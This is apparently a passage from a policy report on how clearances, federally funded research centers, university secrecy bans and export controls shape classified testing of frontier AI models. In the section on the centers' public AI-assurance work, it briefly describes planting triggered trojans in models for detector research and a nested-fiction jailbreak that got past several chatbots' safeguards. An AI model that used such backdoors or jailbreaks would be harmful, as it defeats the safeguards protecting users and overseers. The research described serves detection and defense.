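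If half of the qualified people are non-citizens, the citizenship rule halves the pool before anyone considers drug use, foreign relatives or willingness to work for the government. A team of five drawn at random from the qualified people would have only about a 3% chance of being all citizens, but a 97% chance of including at least one. An agency that insists on clearing a whole existing team will therefore usually fail, but it can usually find one member who is eligible to apply.

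Non-citizens can still do most unclassified work, though export controls and research-security checks limit some of it.

### Residence in the United Kingdom

The UK's highest regular level of clearance is Developed Vetting, which allows frequent, unsupervised access to Top Secret material. It involves a detailed interview and a review of the applicant's finances. Applicants normally need to have lived in the UK for ten years, though departments can make exceptions. The level below, Security Check, normally requires five years of residence. It allows regular access to Secret material and occasional supervised access to Top Secret material.

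British citizenship isn't a general requirement for either level, though some posts are reserved for citizens. The two countries' rules can therefore exclude different people. A foreign researcher may qualify for Developed Vetting after twelve years in London, while a British researcher just back from six years at a California AI company may have trouble. The second case matters to AISI because many of the best jobs in the field it recruits from are in California.

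In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, said that long and restrictive clearance processes can keep experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. His account is useful because he worked at AISI, but it is a personal view, and the article doesn't say how many people the process affected or how long they waited.

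### Clearances in a crisis

O'Brien and colleagues were mainly interested in emergencies, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or an AI agent spreading across networks. They estimate that the government would need outside experts within days or weeks. Even its faster hiring routes usually take three to six months, and each has a drawback:

- An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the government share the cost of borrowing someone, but not from a for-profit company. This rules out the staff of the leading AI developers.
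- Expert and consultant appointments are open to company staff, who then can't do work that the agency's regular employees already do.
- Schedule A appointments allow broader work, but the agency can't share the cost with the person's employer.

Researchers who own shares in an AI company also face conflict-of-interest rules. Having to sell stock makes a few weeks of government service unattractive. Temporary "special government employees" get some relief and can keep drawing their normal salary, but they still can't work on matters that would directly affect their own finances.

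Contracts may be quicker. Interviewees said an agency with a suitable contract in place can order work within weeks, or two months at most. Contractors' staff are generally not subject to the personal conflict-of-interest rules. They still need clearances, so the agency has to start vetting them before an emergency.

### Ways around the wait

The report's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps of experts whom the government would clear and train in advance. Members would keep their normal jobs until an agency called on them. The vetting would be fairly cheap. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost a little over $1 million, plus training and administration.

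Members of a reserve would not have to wait for clearances, but they would all have to be citizens. A reserve is also better suited to a crisis than to routine testing, because special government employees can serve no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. A single six-month, full-time evaluation would use up that allowance. A contractor's employee who has had no access for more than two years needs a new clearance. Several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join a reserve run by the Department of Homeland Security.

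Splitting the team by clearance is probably the most practical option for ordinary evaluations. The uncleared members, who are the majority, write the software, develop ways to draw out a model's full ability, and practice on public material. One or two cleared members then run the test on classified material. NNSA and Anthropic divided their work on the nuclear classifier roughly this way.

Dividing a team into cleared and uncleared members works better for some tests than for others. If the model does something strange on the classified system, the uncleared members who understand it best can't see what happened. They have to rely on a cleared colleague's description, which someone must check for classified information. The cleared members therefore need expertise in AI as well as a clearance.

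Agencies can also clear the developers' staff, as with the OpenAI researchers who advise on nuclear work at Los Alamos. These employees know the model best and can quickly tell whether a poor result is due to the model or the test. They also have a financial interest in a reassuring result, so they seem better suited to explaining the model than to evaluating it.

The employer of researchers who do classified work usually needs a facility clearance, which depends partly on the employer's foreign ownership and ties. The paperwork can be slow. At the March meeting, an industry representative complained that companies take months to answer one question, about any agreements with foreign persons. A large AI developer with customers and investors worldwide would presumably find that question especially tedious.

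The remaining option is to avoid secrets by testing a harmless task that requires similar skills, as the Los Alamos proinsulin experiment did. Anyone can work on such a test, and other teams can repeat it, but it is hard to know whether success on the harmless task predicts success on the dangerous one.

A small cleared team could check whether the public test ranks models the same way as the secret one by running several models on both. If five models ranked in the same order on both tests, that would be decent evidence, because two unrelated rankings of five models match only once in 120 times. But announcing the match would reveal the secret test's ranking to anyone who had the public scores, so the agency would have to decide whether it could announce it.

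## Federally funded research centers and university-affiliated laboratories

An agency that wants a secret AI test can pay an institution that already has cleared staff and secure rooms, instead of recruiting experts, finding them a secure room and waiting months for their clearances. The US government keeps dozens of research institutions on long-term contracts, partly for this purpose. Some, including nearly all the DOE laboratories, are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Others are university-affiliated research centers (UARCs), which are part of universities and work mainly for the Pentagon.

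Twelve agencies sponsor 41 FFRDCs, according to the congressional report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026). DOE sponsors 16 and the Pentagon ten. Not all of them do secret work; one, for example, is a solar observatory. In fiscal year 2024, FFRDCs spent over $31 billion of federal research money, and their share of federally funded research has grown from 5% in 1953 to 17%. The Pentagon sponsors all 15 university-affiliated research centers (UARCs).

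### The legal bargain

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC meets a long-term research need that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. To do this, it gets more access than ordinary contractors do to government employees, facilities and data, including suppliers' proprietary data. In return, it must be objective and independent, avoid organizational conflicts of interest, and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor.

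An FFRDC also cannot compete with private firms for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. This should make companies more willing to let it examine their products. A commercial tester that learned how a company's AI system works might later sell the government a rival system, whereas an FFRDC has much less to gain from what it learns.

A written sponsoring agreement sets out the center's mission and whether it may work for anyone other than the sponsor. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025) limits each agreement to five years, but the sponsor can renew it after a review, and these relationships often last for decades. Gallo notes that the Pacific Northwest laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

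The ban on competing doesn't cover an FFRDC's parent organization, so a university or think tank that runs one can still bid for other federal work. FFRDCs have also had more trouble getting company data than the regulation suggests. GAO's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020) describes a pilot program that the Pentagon started in 2017 because its centers sometimes had to ask hundreds of contractors for permission to use their data.

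No statute defines a UARC. The Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010) describes it as a university research organization that maintains an engineering or research capability the Pentagon considers essential. It must receive on average more than $6 million a year in Pentagon contracts awarded without competition, or $2 million if it became a UARC before fiscal year 2010. A UARC has similar duties and access to an FFRDC, but the two differ in several ways:

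| | FFRDC | UARC |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A university, another nonprofit or a company | A university or college |
| Education | Not a required part of its mission | A required part of its mission |
| Competing for federal contracts | Barred, except to run an FFRDC | Allowed for science and technology work unless its contract forbids it, but generally not against industry for development or production |
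| Congress's cap on staff time | Applies to the Pentagon's ten centers | Does not apply |

If a university-affiliated research center (UARC) makes its capabilities available to one industrial partner, it must offer them equally to all potential partners. This rule could complicate AI testing, because a UARC that helped one AI developer test a model might have to offer the same help to that developer's competitors.

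### How an agency places a sensitive test

Suppose an Air Force office wants to know whether an enemy could fool the AI software that identifies vehicles in its drone video. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The office describes the task and chooses a center whose mission covers it. If it chooses a UARC, it must explain to the UARC's primary sponsor and contracting office why that laboratory should do the work.
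2. The primary sponsor reviews the request. If the center is a Pentagon FFRDC, the sponsor must approve the task before it goes on contract, and the center must have enough of its capped staff time left.
3. A contracting officer places an order under the center's existing contract and adds money to it, so the office doesn't have to run a new competition.
4. The center assigns cleared staff and a secure room. At the Navy's UARCs, the Navy UARC Office sponsors the classified material and deals with the authorities that clear facilities.
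5. The staff run the test and write a report. The Pentagon office responsible for the information has the report reviewed for secrets and decides who may read it.

Accounts differ on how closely sponsors control UARCs. GAO's 2018 *Defense Laboratory Authorities* lists prior approval of every task as a rule for FFRDCs only. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* states that UARC sponsors also approve all work.

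An order can cover one study or a whole program. In July 2026, RAND's National Defense Research Institute, an FFRDC, received a $452.5 million order for policy research, modeling and wargames (Jamison, 2026, *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order*). That is more than six times what the institute spent on federally funded research in fiscal year 2024. Under an order like this, a sponsor can start a new study quickly if the subject fits.

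### Who may read the report

Pentagon rules require technical documents to carry a distribution statement, which states whether holders may pass them on. DTIC's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023), from the Pentagon's technical library, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DoD Distribution Statements Definitions for Disclosure Authorization Form* give the wording. The last column below applies that wording to a report on a frontier model.

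| Statement | Who may receive the report | What this would mean for a report on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone | Any researcher could check the results |
| B | US government agencies | CAISI could read it, but the model's developer would have to ask |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors | A developer with a federal contract might be able to read it |
| D | The Pentagon and its US contractors | CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department, would have to ask |
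| E | The Pentagon only | Other research centers would have to ask |
| F | Only those whom the responsible Pentagon office directs | Everyone else would have to ask |

The Pentagon's distribution statements are separate from classification. An unclassified report can carry Statement E, which closes it to almost everyone who works on AI safety. The sponsoring office must give a reason for a restriction, and the Pentagon has long accepted the reason that test results on a commercial product could give its manufacturer an unfair advantage or disadvantage. A sponsor could therefore withhold a poor result for a company's model even if the result would be useless to an enemy.

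According to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Distribution Statement*, an office may use Statement A only on unclassified documents that a competent authority has cleared for public release. The Pentagon's 2010 memorandum on fundamental research should make clearance easier for basic research, but a test of software in a working weapon is unlikely to qualify.

### The centers' public work on AI assurance

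Several of these centers have published work on whether AI systems can be trusted. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a UARC, studied trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, released free tools for making models with trojans so that researchers could practice finding them. They planted trojans in simple models that read handwritten digits, then tried a well-known detection method, which found anomalies in only about 18% of the models. Detection methods have since improved, but frontier models are far more complicated than digit readers.

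Engineers sometimes write an autonomous system's permitted behavior as precise logical rules, believing that people can read the rules and spot mistakes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an FFRDC, tested this common assumption in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023). They asked 62 people to judge whether sets of such rules would keep a simulated agent safe and let it win a game of capture the flag. Participants were right about 45% of the time, no better than chance, and those who already knew this kind of logic tended to be overconfident. The result is important for anyone who plans to have a human approve an AI system's rules, although the participants were checking rules for a game and not for their own system.

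Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, another Pentagon FFRDC, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in November 2023. The team extends the institute's older work on software flaws, in which staff take reports from outside researchers, contact the affected companies and publish warnings. In April 2025 the institute published a warning about two jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards, that worked on chatbots from several companies. In one, the user asked the chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside the first. Because this worked on competing products, it suggested that the companies' safeguards had a common weakness.

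MITRE, a nonprofit, runs six FFRDCs for sponsors including the Pentagon and the Treasury. Together the centers spent about $2.4 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, according to Gallo. In 2020 MITRE, Microsoft and other organizations released a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which MITRE now publishes as ATLAS. It includes real crimes as well as laboratory demonstrations. In one case, two people in China fooled a tax office's facial recognition system and used the access to issue fake invoices worth about $77 million. ATLAS is a good checklist for testers, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is to work on a particular system.

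RAND runs four FFRDCs, but did its best-known work on AI security outside them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and proposed five levels of protection against increasingly capable attackers. They thought the highest level, which would stop the most capable governments, wasn't yet achievable. Philanthropic gifts helped pay for the study. RAND's FFRDCs may have given its researchers useful experience and contacts, but the study is poor evidence that FFRDCs produce public AI safety research.

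Most of this public work concerns methods, small models or commercial products. It doesn't include results from secret military tests of named frontier models, the kind of work that most needs a cleared center.

### What the sponsor pays for

An agency that uses one of these centers works with staff who have known its problems for years. The Applied Physics Laboratory, for example, has worked with the Navy since 1942. Like the DOE laboratories, these centers can start some projects before a sponsor asks. Applied Physics Laboratory officials told GAO that staff had begun work on naval defenses in response to foreign technology, and that the Navy paid for further work after seeing the results.

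Critics say the government could buy much of this from companies. As Gallo recounts, the Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders who advise the Pentagon, concluded in 2016 that companies could provide most of the technical services once available only from FFRDCs. But it also thought there were often sound reasons to use the centers, such as avoiding conflicts of interest and handling companies' confidential information. Those reasons seem especially strong for AI, because a commercial testing firm may depend on the developers whose models it tests.

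Cleared space can be limited. Officials at one center told GAO that sponsors had sometimes been unable or slow to provide secure facilities and equipment. Many of Lincoln Laboratory's buildings were over 60 years old, and MIT considered more than half of them substandard.

Staff time is also scarce. Congress sets a yearly limit on the staff years of technical work that the Pentagon can buy from its FFRDCs. The Department of Defense gives the limit as 6,053, of which 1,148 go to the five centers that do policy studies and analysis. Sponsors ask for far more than the limit allows, so a new AI test usually has to displace or delay other work, even if it occupies only twelve people for six months (six staff years, or about 0.1% of the total). The Software Engineering Institute told GAO that it turned down many requests because of the limit.

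The limit doesn't apply to work for other agencies, so CAISI could hire the Software Engineering Institute without using the Pentagon's allowance, if the institute's sponsor agreed and no private firm could do the work. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also has its own FFRDC, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which MITRE runs. The center spent only $23.6 million in fiscal year 2024. Testing a model's hacking ability would fit the center's mission much better than testing a model's knowledge of biology.

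Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Pentagon from establishing new federally funded research and development centers. The Pentagon can still create university-affiliated research centers, and in 2023 it founded one at Howard University to study tactical autonomy. A university-affiliated center is therefore probably the easier route if the Pentagon wants a new institution for AI assurance.

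It's difficult to say how much overhead adds to the price of an AI test, because the public spending figures cover whole centers. Sponsors usually award the work without competition, so they have no rival bids to compare. University centers told GAO that they couldn't match high private salaries and relied on the appeal of working for a prestigious university. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues list FFRDCs among the places outside government where most of the relevant AI security expertise is found.

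The sponsor's power over a center is a bigger worry for safety research. The sponsor approves the center's tasks, decides whether to renew its agreement and often controls who reads its reports. Conflict-of-interest rules protect a center's judgment mainly from commercial pressure, and much less from government pressure. If a center found that Claude was the safest model for some military task, it would have to tell a department that had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that department could restrict the report.

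Release is sometimes slow because both the center and its sponsor have to review a paper. There seem to be no public figures on how long this takes for AI research. A sponsor could avoid some of this delay by agreeing to a fixed deadline for publishing AI test results, similar to the one the Software Engineering Institute uses for software flaws. The institute normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it first receives a report, whether or not the company has fixed it, and the policy works because everyone knows the deadline in advance.

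### Open and secret results from one project

Supporters can argue that these centers connect open and secret research, since the same institution can publish a method and use it on classified systems. An AI assurance project that produced both a public paper and a restricted report would illustrate this, but no such project seems to be on the public record for RAND, MITRE, the Software Engineering Institute, Lincoln Laboratory or the Applied Physics Laboratory.

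TrojAI comes closest to security-restricted AI safety research. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded the program, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published its tools. The organizers hid some test models from the teams building detectors, but they did so to stop teams from tailoring their detectors to the test. Intelligence agencies may have used the results on secret systems, though IARPA's interest in the subject doesn't show that they did.

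Restricted reports are deliberately hard to find, so their absence from public catalogues is weak evidence that nobody wrote them. Individual researchers may well carry what they learn on a classified project into their open work without revealing secrets, but outsiders can't check this. GAO handles a similar problem by stating in the public version of a sensitive report that a fuller version exists and describing in general terms what it left out. Sponsors could let their research centers do the same whenever the existence of a test isn't itself secret.

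## University bans on classified research

Many universities that manage laboratories that do classified research keep such work out of their own departments. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, for example, but bars classified research on its Cambridge campus, so a professor who wants to test an AI model on classified material has to do it somewhere else. The best-known bans date from the Vietnam War.

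### The protests of 1969

*In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), a review of MIT's policy by five of its professors after the September 11 attacks, traces the policy's history. MIT did secret research on a huge scale during the Second World War, when its radar laboratory had nearly 4,000 staff. By the early 1950s its president, James Killian, thought classified research didn't belong on campus, and MIT moved such work from its electronics laboratory to Lincoln Laboratory.

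Some MIT professors and students held a research strike on March 4, 1969, to urge scientists to turn from military technology to environmental and social problems. Much of the anger concerned the Instrumentation Laboratory, which Charles Stark Draper had founded and which designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles. A review panel recommended more civilian work and less secrecy at MIT's special laboratories. MIT's governing board then barred new work on systems meant for deployment as weapons. In May 1970 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, announced that the institute couldn't keep running Draper's laboratory under that restriction. The laboratory became an independent nonprofit in 1973, while MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory.

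Stanford's dispute peaked a month after the MIT stoppage, when students occupied a campus electronics laboratory that did classified military work. They also objected to war research at the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organization that the university had founded in 1946. Many protesters wanted Stanford to take closer control of the institute and stop that research. The trustees instead separated the institute from the university, and it continued its defense contract work as an independent organization from 1970.

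The separations therefore moved weapons research out of the universities but did little to reduce it. The secrecy rules have had a more lasting effect on campus. Stanford's faculty senate adopted its policy on April 24, 1969, during the protests, and MIT's current approval system dates from 1975.

### What the policies forbid

MIT's general policy is to "not undertake, on the campus, classified research". Stanford's *Openness in Research* (1969, last revised in 2016) is broader. It bars any research program "that requires secrecy", whether the secrets belong to a government or a company.

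| | MIT | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Classified research on campus | Barred as a general policy | Barred |
| Secret theses | Barred unless the provost approves | Barred |
| Sponsor's veto over publication | Barred as a general policy; companies may get a delay of up to 90 days, or 120 if MIT agrees | Barred; sponsors normally get up to 90 days to review a paper |
| Foreign students and scholars | MIT may not single them out for restrictions | Researchers may not accept controlled information that would put foreign members of the group at a disadvantage |
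| Exceptions | The provost may approve a project that is crucial to MIT's educational mission and necessary for the national good | A few investigators may use controlled information that is peripheral to the project |

The MIT column combines a policy text from 1997 with the guidelines that Chan and colleagues described in 2002. MIT's current *Research Policy and Research Support* still relies on the same section for exceptions. The provost approved no exceptions between 1975 and 2002. MIT's *Holds and restrictions on thesis publication* allows temporary delays for reasons such as patents, privacy or security, but students generally shouldn't do thesis research on campus if they aren't allowed to publish the results.

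Stanford's test for confidential data could matter more to AI safety researchers than its ban on classified work. The test requires that everyone in a research group be able to take part in all the "intellectually significant portions" of a project. If an AI company gave a professor confidential access to an unreleased model but did not allow the professor's students to see its answers, a project that relied centrally on those answers could break the rule, even though nothing in it was classified.

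The University of California, which includes Berkeley, has no systemwide ban on classified research. It normally rejects contracts that limit publication, but a campus chancellor can allow one when national security warrants it. The Harvard Crimson's *Research battle leads to policy flip* (1985) reported that Harvard's rules at the time expressly prohibited research that was classified or otherwise kept from free dissemination. Northeastern University's *Policy on Openness In Research* (2008) bars classified work, publication vetoes and the exclusion of foreign researchers, but a senior research official can grant rare exceptions in the best interests of society.

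Few large universities refuse all restricted research. In about 2017, Northwestern was the only one of the 14 members of the Big Ten, a group of mostly public universities, to do so, according to The Diamondback, the University of Maryland's student newspaper. Restricted research includes unclassified projects with limits on publication or participation, so the other 13 did not necessarily do classified work on campus. They approved few restricted projects, with a maximum of 12 at any one university in a year.

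### Should a professor grade a classified biology evaluation?

Suppose a federal agency has tested a frontier model on questions drawn from secret assessments of a foreign biological weapons program. It asks a virology professor who already has a clearance to grade the answers.

A professor almost certainly couldn't grade answers against a secret answer key on campus at MIT or Stanford. The grading might be necessary for the national good, but it doesn't seem crucial to MIT's educational mission. Stanford's exception wouldn't apply either, because the secret answer key is central to the work. The professor could still do the grading at a government site or a facility such as Lincoln Laboratory. Whether the campus ban is justified depends on whether it does enough good to outweigh the inconvenience of working elsewhere.

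Supporters of a ban argue that science depends on open criticism. Chan and colleagues wrote that results published without details of the method "do not in fact constitute science". If the answer key contains mistakes, the professor's uncleared colleagues can't find them. But the agency will keep this evaluation secret whoever grades it, so refusing to help would only remove a qualified critic. The argument is a better reason not to treat the grading as ordinary scholarship than to ban it. Under Stanford's policy, work shouldn't count toward appointments or promotions unless the university's whole advisory board can examine it.

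A stronger argument for a ban is that it protects students' freedom to publish. One of the professor's students might be writing an unclassified thesis on how well AI models troubleshoot virology experiments. Chan and colleagues warned that officials would be more likely to classify a thesis, even one already under way, if the student worked where faculty did classified research. They also noted that papers on unclassified work often need government review before publication because one author does classified work. The student could then wait months to publish because of classified information they had never seen. Grading off campus reduces the risk to the thesis, but the professor may still need to submit a joint paper for review.

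Foreign students would lose little if the professor spent two weeks grading elsewhere, but much more if the university built a secure laboratory for a five-year program of such tests. Only US citizens can normally get clearances, so some students in a group would get the professor's time, the interesting results and the contacts in government, while others would not. This would affect many students in computer science, where temporary visas are common.

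The main argument against a ban is public service, which Chan and colleagues considered the only good reason for a university to do classified research. They observed that classified programs can degrade if qualified outsiders don't examine them. A virologist who notices that a test question has two correct answers, or that the "dangerous" answer wouldn't work in a laboratory, would be providing that kind of scrutiny. But a professor can do this just as well in another organization's secure room.

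Some researchers would want access to real threat data, but seeing classified information would leave them in some ways less free to do open research on the same subject. For example, a professor who sees classified test questions might realize that public benchmarks test the wrong skills. This insight could be valuable, but the professor couldn't explain the reason for changing a public benchmark, and the change itself might reveal something secret.

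Taking part might also give academics influence over how the government tests models, since graders with security clearances can object to a bad test from the inside. But universities have sometimes had more influence by refusing. In 1984 the Pentagon proposed contract terms that would have let its reviewers restrict publication of some unclassified findings. The presidents of MIT, Caltech and Stanford told the White House that their universities would refuse research on those terms. The Pentagon's research chief backed the universities, and President Reagan issued his directive protecting fundamental research the following year.

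Banning classified work on campus but allowing researchers to do it elsewhere seems a good compromise for a single grader. It works less well for a project that needs a whole research group or special campus equipment. Chan and colleagues partly addressed this by recommending that MIT offer its facilities in an emergency, for example to analyze biological material, with a fixed end date. Their proposal might cover investigating an attack involving AI, but not routine model testing.

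### Effects on faculty and students

The compromise depends on having a secure room nearby. MIT professors can use Lincoln or Draper, which is close to campus. Chan and colleagues estimated that as many as 75 MIT faculty members held clearances in 2002, mostly through outside organizations such as the Department of Energy. They recommended that MIT hold clearances for faculty who needed them, because a professor who must first apply for one can't respond quickly to a request for help. Universities without secure facilities nearby have fewer options. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposes secure rooms that universities and small companies could share.

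Faculty can also consult privately. The University of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* policy lets faculty use classified information off campus if related work on campus stays open, and makes them responsible for getting their own clearances. In February 2025 Stanford's faculty senate tightened its consulting rules to require professors to document that an outside client has received a summary of the professor's continuing obligations to the university (*Senate hears update on federal policy matters, approves research policy changes*, 2025). This makes conflicts easier to spot but doesn't reveal what a professor learned or did in a classified meeting.

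Classified research is riskier for junior faculty than for senior faculty. The University of Iowa's *Principles Governing Access to Research Information* (2025) warns that classified and export-controlled work may complicate promotion and tenure, and advises untenured faculty to ask how it will affect them. An assistant professor who spends a year on a classified evaluation may have nothing to show a hiring committee, however good the work was, whereas a famous professor's career can withstand a gap in publications. The government may therefore find it easier to recruit senior academics, who don't always have the most hands-on experience of testing language models.

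Students mostly miss out on classified research. Chan and colleagues recommended that no MIT student should need a clearance or classified material for a thesis, though students could take summer or part-time jobs in classified research. Draper supported 50 to 60 MIT graduate students as fellows at the time, and most of its research space was unclassified. A similar arrangement could let AI safety students work on unclassified parts of a government project, as long as their theses didn't depend on the classified parts.

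Universities with these policies also have to turn down some funding. As of 2002, MIT had refused every government request to review its results for "sensitive" information before publication, because nobody had defined the term. Letting a sponsor veto publication can also subject a project to export controls. Stanford could give a sponsor 90 days to comment on a paper but could not let the sponsor block its publication.

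A ban on publication vetoes is awkward for research on dangerous capabilities, where a veto may exist for safety. In Hong and colleagues' trial with 153 novices, a private board that included representatives of two funders had to authorize publication. An agreement letting such a board block a Stanford team's paper indefinitely would probably break the university's openness policy. Stanford's dean of research can approve a longer delay than usual, but only if the researchers can publish within a defined period.

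No one knows how much AI safety research these rules have prevented. The MIT and Stanford policies predate frontier models, and the best-documented effects on faculty and students come from weapons work and engineering. A useful count would list the AI evaluations that universities declined, the clause behind each refusal, and whether anyone did the work elsewhere. The bans may have driven important testing off campus, but clearances and low government pay may already have deterred most academics.

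### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Some universities are now relaxing their rules in order to attract defense money. The University of Minnesota introduced a faster system for approving exceptions in July 2025, the Minnesota Daily reported:

| Risk level under the new system | Typical restriction | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No participants from certain foreign countries | An associate vice president for research |
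| Medium | Only US citizens and permanent residents | The vice president for research |
| High | No publication, or no non-US participants at all | The vice president, after a full committee review |

Previously, a faculty senate subcommittee reviewed every exception. An internal presentation argued that this process discouraged some research, and a 2023 task force had also complained that reviewers might lack the expertise to judge national security work. But "low risk" is an odd label for a rule that could exclude a Chinese doctoral student from their adviser's main project, and the full committee no longer has to review such a rule.

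Most of the growth in restricted research at Minnesota came before July 2025, so the new system can't explain it. The university approved at most one such project a year from 2010 to 2019, and has averaged five a year over the past five years. The total is still small, and the published figures don't show how many projects involved AI. Perry Leo, who heads the aerospace engineering department, values defense funding but wants doctoral students to publish openly. Richard McGehee, a mathematician, thinks secret research doesn't belong on campus.

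In February 2026, the University of New Mexico opened a consultation on its classified research policy, which it hadn't revised since 1973. UNM's *Proposed changes to E10* (2026) cites compliance with federal law as the reason. The faculty's research committee drafted the changes with the university's security officer.

The biggest new project is at the University of Michigan, whose regents voted 7–1 on November 19, 2026, to go ahead with a $1.25 billion computing center for the university and Los Alamos. Michigan Engineering's *U-Michigan announces most advanced AI research complex* (2025) described it as a center for AI. The university now calls it a research computing center. Many residents of Ypsilanti Township, where it will be built, call it a data center and oppose it. Gault's *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On* (2026) reports that construction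 should start in late 2027.

Joy Rohde, a historian, Michigan professor and critic of the plan, writes in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (2026) that Los Alamos would get 85% of the floor space and use it mainly for classified nuclear weapons research. The university would have to find $850 million, the state has granted $100 million, and Los Alamos would contribute $300 million. However, *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026) reports that the university's president told a member of Congress that Los Alamos had not committed any funds.

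Michigan tried something similar from 1946, when it began running the Willow Run Laboratories, a largely classified military research site about 15 miles from downtown Ann Arbor. In the 1950s a faculty committee couldn't agree on any basic justification for the university's involvement, but recommended keeping the laboratories because they brought in too much money to give up. It then tried to connect them to the campus with research grants, and Rohde found that psychologists and even philosophers recast their work as relevant to combat surveillance to get the grants. AI safety researchers could face the same temptation, since work on model reliability is easy to describe as weapons research if a sponsor wants to fund that.

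The new center may have less university oversight than Willow Run did. University officials with clearances could review Willow Run's contracts and results, but Michigan officials concede they probably won't know what Los Alamos does in its part of the building.

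## Export controls on models and on foreign colleagues

A university that refuses all classified work still has to follow export controls, because they cover unclassified technology too. The main US rules for AI are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, mostly for civilian products and knowledge that also have military uses. Under these rules an export can be a shipment, an email or a conversation in an American laboratory. In June 2026 the department also treated the use of two AI models over the internet as an export, and Anthropic shut both models down worldwide.

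### Five questions before sharing anything

A researcher who wants to share something with a foreign colleague can work through the regulations in this order:

1. Do the regulations cover it? They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Other agencies have their own rules for nuclear weapons data and most military technology.
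2. Is it already public, or is it the result of fundamental research? Either takes it outside the regulations. A paper, dataset or model that anyone can download without restriction is public.
3. Is it on the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items in technical detail? Items that the regulations cover but the list doesn't mention rarely need a license.
4. Who will receive it, in which country, and for what purpose? Some recipients and uses are off limits even for unlisted items.
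5. Does that combination require a license, and does an exception apply? BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it a letter.

Most AI safety research doesn't need an export license, because the researchers publish it or because the export control list has no entry for it. But the list includes technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens and for developing software that breaks into computers, so unpublished work on a model's biological or hacking abilities needs more care.

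### How a publication veto removes the exclusion

The exclusion for fundamental research is in section 734.8 of the regulations, which defines such research much as President Reagan's 1985 directive did. The section adds the condition that the researchers must intend to publish their results. Legally, they intend to publish only to the extent that they are free to do so without restriction. If a sponsor can forbid publication, they don't meet this condition, even if the sponsor never objects.

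Some reviews before publication are harmless. A sponsor may check a paper for confidential information that the sponsor supplied, or for patentable inventions if the check delays publication only temporarily. Federal agencies and FFRDCs may also review their own scientists' work, but the section doesn't extend this permission to university-affiliated research centers.

Suppose a company pays a university team to study how well a model finds weaknesses in power-grid software. One draft of the contract gives the company 60 days to remove its own confidential data from the paper. The team's results stay outside the regulations, and every member can see them. Another draft lets the company block the paper if it thinks the results are dangerous. If the university signs that one:

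1. The team isn't free to publish, so the law no longer treats its results as intended for publication.
2. The exclusion doesn't apply, and the unpublished results become subject to the regulations.
3. The university has to check whether the results match an entry on the control list, such as the one for technology used to develop intrusion software.
4. If they do, explaining them to a foreign student on the team may require a license, depending on the student's country and on whether an exception applies.

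A university that loses the exclusion doesn't automatically need a license. It mostly has extra paperwork if no entry on the list matches. The exclusion returns once the sponsor gives up its veto or the veto expires.

A veto over publication for safety reasons, such as the one held by the board that authorized publication of Hong and colleagues' trial, could have the same effect. The regulations list some reviews that don't have this effect, but a review by such a board isn't among them. A lawyer could argue that the definition of fundamental research mentions only restrictions accepted for "proprietary or national security reasons", and that a funder's concern for public safety is neither, but a university would be taking a risk if it relied on this argument.

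Researchers can also lose part of the exclusion without any sponsor. If they leave a dangerous method out of their paper and keep it restricted, that method becomes subject to the regulations. Emailing it to one trusted expert abroad might then require a license, even though export law would allow them to post it publicly online.

### Three colleagues ask for the weights

The exclusion covers what researchers discover, not controlled technology they start with, so it doesn't cover unreleased weights that a developer lends to a university. Suppose an American university laboratory has such weights, and three of its members ask for a copy.

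| Colleague | A "foreign person" under the regulations? | Legal effect of handing over the weights in the US | Eligible for a US security clearance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | Not an export | Yes |
| Permanent resident, a citizen of India | No | Not an export | No |
| Doctoral student on a visa, a citizen of India | Yes | An export to India | No |

The deemed-export rule applies only to the student. The rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treats any release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". If the student had become a permanent resident of Canada before coming to the United States, the release would count as an export to Canada.

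The laboratory could probably still give the student the weights without a license, because as of December 2026 the control list has no entry for model weights as such. It would have to check that the student isn't on a list of restricted people and doesn't plan a prohibited use. The developer's contract may well be stricter than the law.

The citizen can also make an export, by emailing the weights to a co-author in London or carrying them there on a laptop.

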